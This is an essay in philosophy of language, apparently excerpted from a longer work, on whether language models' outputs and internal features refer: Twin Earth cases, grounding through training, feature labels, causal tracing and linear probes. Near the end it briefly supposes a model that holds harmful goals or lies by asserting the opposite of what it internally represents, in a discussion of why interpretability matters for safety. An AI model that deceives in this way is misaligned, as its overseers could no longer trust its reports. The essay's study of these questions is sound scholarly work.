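Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask what distinguishes a meaningful sentence from a pattern that only looks like one. Suppose that ants walking through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The pattern is not about anybody. Suppose instead that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words to a friend. His sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

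Luke first heard of Peano in a one-sentence article, which mistakenly said something about Peano that is true of Gödel instead. This is the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano, but he can still refer to Peano, much as people can refer to Moses while being wrong about what he did. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, reading the article made Luke part of a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

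A language model trained on the same article might join that community too. Sceptics object that a model receives only the forms of words, which do not determine what the words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have a history of use, which can fix what they refer to even if the model has no access to that history. They compare the model with Izzy, an imaginary man who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only by text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write fairly normally, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano.

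On this account, the word "water" refers to H₂O when the Earth network produces it and to XYZ when its twin does. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to prove that models belong to a speech community. They consider whether membership might require drawing the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but they doubt this would exclude models, which are good at learning connections between words.

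Kripke, whose work on names inspired this approach, set a condition that may be harder to meet. He says that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from (quoted in Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*). Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

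Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention must be undemanding, since children use names without thinking about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have even an implicit intention of this kind. Koch goes further in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). He assumes models have no mental states but argues that they can still inherit reference for names and what he calls paradigm terms, because reference requires no intention that models lack. In a reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green calls this strategy "needlessly controversial" and proposes an alternative based on J. L. Austin's work on speech acts. Koch has since defended the original account.

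Kripke's aardvark example shows why he needed some condition, because a chain of use has to end when somebody gives a name a new bearer. The example leaves open whether continuing the chain requires a positive intention or only the absence of a new naming. A model trained to predict text continues existing uses by default. If a user writes that Napoleon is her aardvark, the model will normally use the name for the aardvark in the rest of the conversation. Models therefore seem to meet the weaker condition, but Kripke's words support the stronger one, which requires an intention.

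*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* offers a way around the problem. It denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but holds that the outputs can still get meaning and truth values from the intentions of the model's designers. Designers on Earth presumably intend their model to produce sentences about Earth, so its word "water" would again refer to H₂O.

### From output words to internal features

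These arguments are about the words that models produce. Koch, for example, defends a claim about what the words refer to and sets aside what a model might intend to refer to by them. Unlike the word "water", which people used long before anyone trained a model, a model's internal "water" feature came into existence during training, and nobody has ever used it to talk about anything. Designers usually have no intentions about individual features either, because they let training produce them.

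A defender could propose that a feature refers to whatever the words that activate it refer to. This works for a feature that is active only on the word "water" and its translations, but less well for one that is also weakly active on words for many other things, or one that promotes different words from those that activate it. The defender would have to say which words determine the referent.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the difference between outputs and internal states with an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which takes about 100,000 numbers describing a loan applicant and produces a credit score. An applicant named Lucie gets 550. The bank can explain why this number measures creditworthiness, because programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Lucie then asks what the number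 13,483, produced by a neuron in the middle of the network, means about her. The bank replies that this number doesn't mean anything by itself. The training partly supports this reply, because the programmers compared each final score with an assessor's score but never compared the middle neuron's number with anything.

Cappelen and Dever's theory could apply to internal states. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever hold that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. They combine this with the idea of a mental file, a collection of information somebody associates with a name. Luke's file on Peano contains a falsehood, but it is about Peano if its information came mainly from him. A "water" feature might work as a file if it brings together the information about water in the training text. The dominant source of that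 information would be H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

It is hard to say what makes a source dominant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. Suppose 40% of its occurrences in the training text come from articles about the boxer Muhammad Ali and no other man accounts for more than 1%. If a bank's chatbot then told a customer named Muhammad his credit score, its sentence would be about the boxer.

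This objection assumes that the model represents the name in the same way every time. That is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but later layers change it according to the surrounding words, so the boxer and the customer may have different representations. Another problem is that everything written about water has many causes, including the writers, their teachers and their printers. Cappelen and Dever need a reason to choose the liquid from among these causes without already assuming that the text is about it.

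### What training selects a feature to track

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière propose a tie that applies directly to internal states. Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He compared the program to somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Language models calculate with vectors instead of symbols, but relating one vector to another seems no more helpful than looking up one Chinese word after another.

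Researchers have used the word "grounding" for several ways of giving words meaning beyond their definitions in other words. Some want to connect words with sensory and motor representations, and others with a store of knowledge or with an understanding that speakers share. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these explains how the sensory representations or the stored knowledge come to be about the world. The relevant kind of grounding is referential grounding, which connects a representation with the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant notion but considers the problem unsolved.

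Drawing on theories of representation in animals, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

- The state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
- Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

Certain neurons in the visual system represent edges because evolution favoured them for responding to edges. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because nothing selected smoke for carrying that information. Selection also explains error, since a neuron that fires when there is no edge fails to do what evolution selected it to do.

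Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a model as another link in such a chain of testimony.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's initial training rewards it only for predicting text. For a text with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, training reduces the loss

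$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss depends on the world only through the text. Suppose that in the training text the phrase "The man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete was" continues with "Peano" 90% of the time and with "Gödel" 10% of the time. A model that gives these same probabilities has an average loss of 0.33 on the next word. A model that gives "Gödel" 90% and "Peano" 10% has a loss of 2.08, so training favours the model that repeats the mistake.

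This shows that a model succeeds at this task by matching the text, whatever the facts are. It does not show that the model's "Peano" feature fails to refer to Peano, since Luke repeats the same mistake and still refers to him. Similarly, a feature that helps to predict what people write about a bridge will survive training even if most of what they write is wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that next-token prediction by itself is a function within language and does not seem enough for reference.

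They therefore look to later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the model to score well with that network. If the people prefer true answers, success depends partly on facts outside the text. A state that helps the model answer "Gödel" may now survive because it carries information about who proved the theorem. This is the best case for the theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard of this kind, as when a user lists colours with their numerical codes and asks for another colour's code.

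An obvious objection is that human feedback rewards answers that people believe, not answers that are true. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the loss that the second network learns to reduce:

$$-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *r* is the score the network gives to an answer. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Raters who all thought that Peano proved the theorem would teach the network to prefer "Peano". Arai and Tsugawa see this kind of training as support for a consensus theory of truth for language models.

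Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state does not have to be accurate to have the function of tracking something. A prey animal may often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does it less harm than a missed attack. Raters can also make mistakes, as long as their preferences depend on the facts often enough to explain which states survive. That dependence is plausible when raters can check an answer, but much less so when they go by how convincing it sounds.

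The paper appeared in a journal in 2026. In a Brains Blog post about it, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough after all to tie a feature to something in the world. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces, because these determine which moves are legal. Researchers have found that such models encode these positions and that the encoding affects their output.

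The rules of a game tie the moves to the position far more strictly than anything ties a bridge to what people write about it. The example is also limited because the same list of moves could come from a game on a wooden board or on a screen, so predicting moves selects for tracking the position but not for tracking one board rather than another. Predicting text about water might similarly select for tracking whatever behaves as the text describes.

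Under this theory, what the two "water" features refer to therefore depends on how the engineers train the networks. If training only rewards predicting text, both features have the same function, and it does not favour either liquid as the referent. If people on each planet, who still know no chemistry, also reward true answers, the features could have different referents. The raters would make the same choices, so the weights would still be identical, but raters on Earth would be rewarding truths about H₂O and raters on Twin Earth truths about XYZ. However, a state that tracked any clear, drinkable liquid would have earned the same rewards on Earth as one that tracked only H₂O. A defender of the theory has to explain why the function concerns the chemical kind and not the appearance.

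Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that a model's contents may not match human concepts. Training might select a feature because it tracks something people have no word for, in which case "water" would be only the nearest label.

In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents temperature or pressure, because they do not claim that representation requires a mind. Representation would then be a modest achievement. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful grounding is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least mean that a feature label can be correct or incorrect.

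### Cameras, robots and instruments

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against the common expectation that a model must see or touch things before it can refer to them. They imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. Engineers train a network on the recordings of millions of people to predict each few seconds from what came before. The network would connect the word "water" with the look of a lake and the sound of a tap. But it would be trained to predict recordings, just as a language model is trained to predict text, so the same doubt would arise about what its states track.

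Adding photographs to the two networks' training data would not distinguish them either. XYZ looks exactly like H₂O, so the photographs could be identical and the weights would still match. The photographs are more directly connected to the local liquid than text is, because light from the liquid helped to produce them. A theorist who thinks this connection fixes reference would say that the Earth feature refers to H₂O and its twin to XYZ. But the same light also carries information about the surface of the lake, the weather and the camera, so the theorist needs to explain why the feature refers to the liquid rather than to one of these.

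Systems that learn by acting are the strongest candidates for having features tied to things in the world. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose developers train them on images, language, the state of the robot's body and its movements. If engineers trained such a robot to fill a glass from a jug, some of its internal states would survive training because they help to get water into the glass, whatever anybody believes about water. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with attaching a finished language model to a robot's body to translate commands. In that case, the body's movements have not shaped the language model's states.

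A robot also raises the question of which contact matters. Suppose that the engineers ship a robot from Earth to Twin Earth, where it starts to pour XYZ. The possible ties then give different referents for its "water" feature:

| What fixes the referent | Trained and used on Earth | Trained on Earth, now used on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| The history of the word "water" | H₂O | H₂O |
| What training selected the feature to track | H₂O | H₂O, unless retraining changes its function |
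| What the sensors now detect | H₂O | XYZ |

Harman's verdict on the traveller whose spaceship landed in XYZ, that her word kept its usual referent, suggests that present contact is not enough.

If each network had a chemical sensor and could request an analysis of the local liquid, one would receive the text "H₂O" and the other "XYZ". Further training on these results would give the networks different weights. Someone comparing the networks could then see that they differed, but she would have to know what the sensors had measured to know which liquid each string stood for.

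### The case that outputs have no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless because meaning requires intentions and models lack the right ones. In their example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her listeners can see what the object is and would naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. What she said therefore depends partly on what she had in mind.

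According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has nothing similar in mind. It receives tokens, each with the same number whatever it means in context, and it is trained to predict tokens. If it outputs "A bat is a mammal", people naturally think of the animal, but only because they pretend that a competent speaker produced the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning.

The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, replies that a similar description of a brain would not mention intentions either, even though people have intentions and no single neuron does. This is a fair reply to any argument that moves directly from the parts to the whole. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have a more specific argument, which depends on their view of what implicit beliefs and intentions are.

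On their view, a person has an implicit belief if she has internal units that correspond to certain things and vary systematically with them. She has an implicit intention if such a unit explains her behaviour. In their example, Sita answers a question about travelling across New York by recalling facts about the subway, whereas they say a model only goes from one sequence of tokens to the next. But the Texas feature in Anthropic's attribution graph for the Dallas question seems much closer to what they require than their description of tokens suggests.

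Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the feature varies with text about Texas, not with Texas itself. The dispute would then be about whether an indirect connection through text is enough. Mandelkern and Linzen try to show that it is, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that a model's outputs could have meaning without intentions, much as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* does. They think that models preserve meaning because they are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistical patterns as English text, training on it would plausibly lead to a network with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models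 are sensitive to patterns in text and not to intelligibility.

This is a reasonable objection to Lederman and Mahowald's claim about sensitivity, but it does not show that the outputs lack referents. Putnam's human duplicates also match internally, and most philosophers conclude that their words still refer, but to different liquids. Anyone who infers that the outputs are meaningless because the networks are identical would need to explain why the same inference fails for people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the difference by saying that people have intentions, so the case of English* adds little to their original argument.

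If they are right, neither network's word "water" refers to anything, though readers on Earth will interpret it as H₂O and readers on Twin Earth as XYZ. A feature label would presumably be another such interpretation. Arai and Tsugawa also do without a connection to the world, but they still hold that the words have meaning. They apply Brandom's inferentialism to language models and explain meaning by the relations among expressions. On their view, the two networks' words could have the same meaning, and we would not need to assign a liquid to either word.

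### Rhee's referential profiles

Rhee accepts that words can inherit reference through a chain of use but argues that the chain leaves out what happens inside the model. One chain links "Paris" to the capital of France, and another links it to a city in Texas. A model has to respond to the right one in each context, and a history of use does not explain how it does so. Rhee proposes that reference also involves a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, associations and ways of accepting correction that allows a word or a conversation to pick out a particular thing.

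People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. Rhee thinks a model can have only a derivative version, which training extracts from traces of human practice in text. The profile for the Golden Gate Bridge would include its connections with San Francisco, its appearance and its history. He thinks a model may store its profiles in superposition, and he takes features for particular people and places as indirect evidence that such profiles exist.

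The proposal is most convincing as an account of how a model uses a word that already refers. Luke's case shows that a profile cannot determine the referent, since almost everything in his profile for "Peano" fits Gödel. So does the case of the identical networks, whose profiles for "water" match in every detail. Rhee keeps the historical chain to help determine the referent, and it leads to H₂O for one network and XYZ for the other. His view therefore has the same general structure as a two-factor theory, with the profile as the internal factor and the chain as the external one.

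It may also be a mistake to ask what a single feature refers to. Rhee criticises what he calls referential atomism, which treats reference as a relation between one isolated expression and one isolated object. Suppose a larger autoencoder replaced the "water" feature with separate features for rain, drinking and lakes. An atomist would have to decide which of them, if any, referred to H₂O. On Rhee's view, the features could all belong to a profile through which the model's sentences are about H₂O, even if no single feature refers to it.

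## Whether the objection applies to feature labels

On Rhee's view, something has to connect a model's internal profile with the thing at the far end of a historical chain. A researcher who labels a single feature "Golden Gate Bridge" needs a similar connection, because she has measured a role and named a referent. According to the linking objection, nothing in a two-factor theory explains why a given role goes with a given referent. The objection applies to her label too, because she has to explain why this pattern of causes and effects is the role of a feature for that bridge.

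A critic might be asking what makes the feature refer to the bridge, when the same measurements would fit something else. Or the critic might grant that it refers to the bridge and ask why its effects suit a bridge. Some replies answer only the second question.

### The case that it applies

Chalmers finds two principles in most theories of what internal states represent. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, it represents the target of the behaviour it drives. Researchers test a feature's information when they collect the inputs that activate it, and its use when they steer the network with it.

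However, these tests do not link features directly to things in the world. The bridge feature's activity correlates with passages about the bridge and pictures of it, whereas an edge-detecting neuron's firing correlates with edges in front of the animal. Grindrod makes the related point that pretraining in a sense gives a model direct access only to facts about how words are distributed in text. Steering has a similar limit. Chalmers would count both talking about cats and seeking them out as evidence that a system's state represents cats. But a researcher who classifies a steered model's output as talk about the Golden Gate Bridge has already interpreted the words.

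Cappelen and Dever follow Kripke in holding that a symbol's reference does not depend on how it fits into a network's calculations. If they are right, even a complete set of measurements of a feature's role in those calculations would not settle what the feature refers to.

The words of the label also come from the interpreter. Suppose that engineers on Earth train a network and send a copy to Twin Earth before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry of water. Researchers on both planets run the same tests on the same weights and write the same label, "water". The label refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because its referent depends on how people in each laboratory use the word, not on the network. The two copies share one training history, so if that history fixes the feature's referent, the labels cannot both be right. Neither laboratory could tell from its results which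 label was wrong.

Labelling is also difficult when the tests give conflicting results, as in the earlier example of a feature that is active on passages about the bridge but promotes talk of yeast. According to Chalmers, theorists increasingly appeal to both information and use. A theory that combines them needs a rule for cases where they conflict, and labelling programs do not supply one. An explainer given only the activating passages will produce the label "Golden Gate Bridge", while one given only the promoted words will produce a label about baking.

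### Labels as translations

A defender can reply that a label is only a translation. Someone who translates the French word "pont" as "bridge" does not need a theory of what makes either word refer to bridges. As Chalmers explains, David Lewis described a similar task in 1974, in which an interpreter is given all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. The interpreter might record that Karl believes, to a certain degree at a certain time, the proposition expressed by some sentence of the interpreter's own language. This record is still supposed to be true of Karl.

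A label can translate a feature only if the feature already means something. Block distinguishes inherited meaning from autonomous meaning. The words on a page have inherited meaning, because a reader has to translate them into her own internal language to understand them. At least some of the representations in her brain have autonomous meaning, because they need no translation. A feature is like a representation in the brain in that later layers respond to it whether or not anyone has labelled it. But this shows only that the feature has its role without an interpreter. It might still have no referent until somebody assigns it one.

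Translation also requires some similarity of role. Block holds that if an alien's inferences differed too much from ours, we could not translate what it said. A researcher who found the bridge feature that promotes yeast might similarly decide that it had no good label. If researchers publish mainly the features they can label easily, the published examples will have roles that suit their labels, whatever the rest of the network is like. Selection may therefore explain some of the apparent fit between role and referent.

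If the translation defence is meant to explain why the feature refers to the bridge, it only moves the objection to the interpreter. Her word has a role and a referent, and she assigns that referent to the feature because the roles match. The researchers on Earth and Twin Earth do the same with "water", and they arrive at different liquids. A translator of French has more evidence, because French speakers deal with bridges themselves and she can watch what they point at. Someone translating a feature would need a comparable fact about the model, which brings back the question of what ties the feature to the world.

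### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers could instead treat a label as a revisable hypothesis. A naturalist can label some tracks "fox" without a theory of what foxes are, and change the label if she learns that a neighbour's dog uses the path. Similarly, a researcher can test whether "Golden Gate Bridge" or "San Francisco landmarks" better describes a feature by checking how it responds to pictures of Alcatraz.

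This is a good answer wherever the rival labels predict different results. It explains why a researcher can justifiably prefer "bridge" to "bread" without first settling the theory of reference. It does not help her choose between the bridge and its duplicate on Twin Earth, because those two labels predict the same activations and outputs. Philosophers also disagree about what kind of fact would make a feature label correct, whereas the naturalist knows that her label is correct if it names the animal that made the tracks.

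That disagreement can affect the choice of experiment. Williams and colleagues ask whether a vector's content depends on its relationship to environmental inputs or to behavioural outputs. If it depends on inputs, the activating examples matter most, and a surprising result from steering may show only that the model uses the feature badly. If it depends on outputs, the same result may show that the label is wrong. A researcher can put off choosing between these views while her tests agree, but she would have to choose in the yeast case.

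### A shared source in human text

An explanation from the way models learn addresses the critic's second question, about why a feature's effects suit its referent. Suppose that, in passages that activate the bridge feature, the next word is "fog" 10% of the time and "yeast" 0.1% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss from the two words of

$$-0.1 \ln 0.1 - 0.001 \ln 0.001 \approx 0.24$$

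A model that swaps the two probabilities has a loss of

$$-0.1 \ln 0.001 - 0.001 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.69$$

Training therefore works against a feature that promotes "yeast" in these passages, unless other parts of the model cancel its effect. This explains why a feature's effects usually suit the text that activates it.

The text suits the bridge for a different reason, which is that some of its writers had driven across the bridge in fog and others had read their accounts. The same people kept the name "Golden Gate Bridge" in use for the bridge. If a model's words get their referents from this history of use, as Mandelkern and Linzen propose, then role and referent match because both come from the people who wrote the text. Koch likewise treats training as a mechanism that sustains reference.

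The explanation also allows for the right exceptions. If writers are wrong about Moses, a model trained on their text will have a role for "Moses" that suits a prophet, even if the name refers to a fig merchant. Roles can also change with the prompt. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a model will tend to give correct information about birds when asked to answer as a bird scientist, but might claim that birds are robots when asked to answer as a conspiracy theorist. On the historical account, "birds" refers to birds in both answers, because the conspiracy theorists in the training text were making false claims about birds.

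The answer depends on whether a word's history gives a model's output its referent, which philosophers dispute. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies to Mandelkern and Linzen that a term's natural history does not generally ground its reference. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, see a separate problem when a model seems to refer to something new, because there is no earlier human use to inherit a referent from.

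Features raise a version of that problem. Training may produce a feature for some regularity in text that people have never named. Human writing would still explain why the feature's effects suit the passages that activate it, but there would be no word to pass on a referent. The appeal to a shared source therefore works best for labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge", which repeat a name people use. Even there, a defender has to argue that the feature, and not only the words, inherits the referent.

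### Counterfactual cases and the kind of reference

Block replied to the linking objection by arguing that a term's role settles what kind of reference it has, because the role includes how people apply the term to counterfactual cases. A defender who used this reply for a feature would have to show that the feature has a role in judging such cases.

Kripke's story about Gödel would be a natural test. Suppose a man called Schmidt, not Gödel, proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but Gödel got the credit. Kripke judges that "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel, because people originally gave him the name. On the rival view, the name refers to whoever proved the theorem, so it would refer to Schmidt. A researcher could tell a model the story, ask it who the name refers to, and then suppress or strengthen the "Gödel" feature to see whether the answer changes.

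*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* called for sustained experiments on a related question, whether models can meet the conditions that Kripke and Putnam set for deferring to other speakers. Putnam's conditions include an intention to refer to the same kind of stuff as other users of the word. To test deference, an experimenter might tell a model that experts have redefined a term's boundaries, or that the model has been misusing the term, and check whether it takes back its earlier statements, as Block's Twin does with "brown".

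The answers would be hard to interpret. A model's training text probably includes discussions of Gödel and Schmidt, so the model could repeat Kripke's verdict without using names the way he describes. New stories with invented names would reduce this problem. People do not all give Kripke's answer either. Li reports that Machery and colleagues (2004) gave undergraduates in the United States and China stories modelled on the Gödel case. The Americans tended to agree with Kripke, while the Chinese participants were more likely to give the descriptive answer. Training text from many communities might support both answers.

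An experiment on free will and determinism gives more reason for caution. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* reports that models understood the deterministic scenarios better than human participants did, but that the models' answers changed with the framing and order of the questions. If a model's answer about whether "Gödel" refers to Gödel or to Schmidt changed with the order of the questions, its answers would not show a settled way of using the name.

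Models' answers can also change too little when the meaning of a question changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares how people and four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur) rated 30 moral scenarios before and after rewording that changed their meaning. The models' ratings of the original scenarios were close to people's, but people's ratings changed much more after the rewording. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely treated the two campaigns as equally moral. The paper concludes that the models generalise by similarity of text rather than meaning. All four models are well behind current ones, which may do better. The result still matters for thought experiments about reference, where changing "H₂O"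 to "XYZ" can change the correct answer while leaving nearly all the text the same.

Block warns that even people's intuitions about a case do not always reflect how a name functions. With a model, a researcher must also infer a feature's role from the model's answers. Each answer depends on many features, so even if the model consistently gave answers that agreed with Kripke's, this would not show that the "Gödel" feature helped to produce them. The researcher would need to intervene on the feature to support that conclusion.

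Even a successful intervention might not reveal a rule that belongs to one feature. If all names share one rule of reference, a network could implement that rule in its general processing of names. The "Gödel" feature might then identify the man, while other parts of the network determined how to treat the story. In that case, the reply could be right about the model's names without being right about any single feature.

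Even if researchers established that a feature refers to whatever has the right causal connection with its activity, they would still have to say which causes count. The nearest cause of the feature's activity is a string of tokens, and the bridge is a much more distant cause. Block faces the same choice among causes in the human case, and he leaves it to the theory of reference. A researcher could therefore learn from his reply what kind of referent to look for, but not that the referent is the bridge.

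### Predicting a model and finding it mistaken

Many uses of a feature label do not require a referent. The steered version of Claude talked about the Golden Gate Bridge because of the effects of one direction in its activations, and an exact copy on Twin Earth would have produced the same words. Someone who wants to predict or prevent that behaviour can rely on narrow content.

Block argues for something similar in psychology, but he allows an exception. If people avoid wide open spaces however they think of them, an observer who knows that Fred must choose between an open space and a city street can predict his choice without knowing whether he thinks of the space as "Copley Square" or as "that". Wide content is enough for this prediction because the space affects Fred however he thinks of it. This exception applies less readily to a model that receives only text, since a place can affect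 its output only through the words or data that reach it.

Chalmers also thinks that narrow content may serve many of the purposes of interpretability. He considers the worry that, if content depends on the environment, nobody can interpret a system from its internal states alone. An interpreter could add facts about the environment where they are available, and otherwise describe the content narrowly, for example as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

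The word "here" may be difficult to apply to a language model, which has no obvious location from which to pick out a liquid. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes how a thinker without senses might use such a word by relying on another speaker. If someone who can see a person says "That person is hungry", the thinker can reply "OK, that person is hungry" and refer to the same person. "Around here" might similarly mean the surroundings of the people who wrote the text. This reading gives the description a clear meaning but makes it depend on the text's history as well as on the model's internal states.

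Whether a state is true depends on more than its narrow content. Suppose that writers on Earth and Twin Earth all report that their Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, but the one on Twin Earth opened in 1936. Two networks trained on these identical texts could have identical states for the opening date, and researchers could change both networks' answers in the same way. If each state refers to the local bridge, only the Earth network's state is true. A researcher who calls the Twin Earth network's state a mistake is relying on what that state refers to.

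### From concepts to propositions

A feature for the bridge does not by itself represent anything that can be true or false, such as the proposition that the bridge opened in 1937. Chalmers therefore distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which aims to identify a system's concepts, from propositional interpretability, which aims to identify its attitudes to propositions, including beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence.

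The difference matters for safety. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, we would also need to know the system's attitude towards it. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, suppose so for the sake of argument, or aim to cause one, and it would act differently in each case.

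Chalmers proposes a research goal he calls thought logging, which is to build a program that lists a system's important attitudes as they occur. His example is a chess program whose log records the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. An engineer could predict the move from this log, but to check whether the judgement was correct, she would also need to know which game it was about.

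Chalmers avoids deciding whether machines have minds by allowing attitudes so general that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees. The thermostat is wrong if the temperature is 70. It is easy to say which temperature matters, because the sensor is exposed to the air of one room. A language model's state for the opening date of a bridge has no sensor connecting it to one bridge, so theories of inherited reference have more to explain.

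### Reading beliefs from activations

According to Chalmers, Meng and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to look for where the language model GPT-J represents the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. When they gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", it continued with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations one part at a time. Apart from activations in the last layer before the output, certain activations in a middle layer did the most to bring "Paris" back.

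Researchers can also edit the layer so that the model says "Rome" instead. The edited model then advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests a change in something like a belief. But when researchers gave an edited model the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Somebody who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would normally use that belief in both directions. Chalmers also notes that the method seems more sensitive to words than to concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. These failures count against the label "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" even if we haven't settled what the state refers to.

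Probing begins from the other side, with facts that the researcher already knows. She collects the activations **x** that a model produces for many inputs, marks each input as true or false, and trains a classifier to predict the marks. The classifier is usually linear, so it computes a score

$$z = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

and predicts "true" when *z* is positive. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021), as Chalmers describes their work, used a small imaginary world in which a text might say that a key is in a chest. Their probes recovered the truth values of such statements from some areas of the network.

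A probe can succeed by tracking something other than truth. Suppose a layer stores two numbers for each sentence. The first is 1 if its place names often occur together in text and −1 otherwise. The second is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and −1 otherwise.

| Sentence | Activations | Truth value | Prediction of a probe with **w** = (1, 0), *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, −1) | True | True |
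| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −1) | False | False |
| Paris is not in France | (1, 1) | False | True |
| Paris is not in Japan | (−1, 1) | True | False |

A researcher who trained and tested this probe only on sentences without "not" would find that it was always right. It is always wrong on the two sentences with "not", because its score depends on which names occur together. Choosing other weights would not fix this. The activations of the two true sentences add up to (0, 0), so their scores add up to 2*b*, and the same is true of the two false sentences. To classify all four correctly, a linear probe would need a positive total for the true sentences but not for the false ones, which is impossible because the totals are equal. A probe on a later layer might succeed if the network combined the two numbers there.

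Chalmers raises the general form of this worry, which is that correlations are easy to find. Interventions can help. In work by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) on the board game Othello, a probe could detect from a model's activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. When the researchers changed the activations to the pattern for a white tile, the model made moves that better suited a white tile, so it was evidently using the state that the probe had found.

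Feng and colleagues (2024) extended probing to propositions with several parts. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Japan, a list of the active concepts does not show who lives where. According to Chalmers, the researchers first used separate probes to find the names and the countries, then used another probe to find values that a name and a country share when the network binds them together. This let them recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy." The method still works only for kinds of statement the researchers chose in advance.

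Probes come closer than feature labels to answering the linking objection in one respect, because the researcher compares activations with facts. But the comparison is hers, and the model may have had no access to those facts when it learned. Facts are also easy to establish in a game or an imaginary world, but Chalmers points out that this is much harder in realistic cases. If the researcher's examples include only sentences on which the training text is correct, a probe for truth and a probe for what people usually write will give the same results. She could distinguish the two by including common falsehoods, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

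The word "true" also matters less for some purposes than for others. To catch a model in a lie, a researcher needs to find that it represents one thing and asserts the opposite. If she reinterprets both the internal state and the sentence as being about the bridge on Twin Earth, they still conflict. Narrow content may therefore be enough to detect the conflict, though Williams and colleagues ask whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires. To detect an honest mistake, however, the researcher has to compare the state with the bridge it is about.

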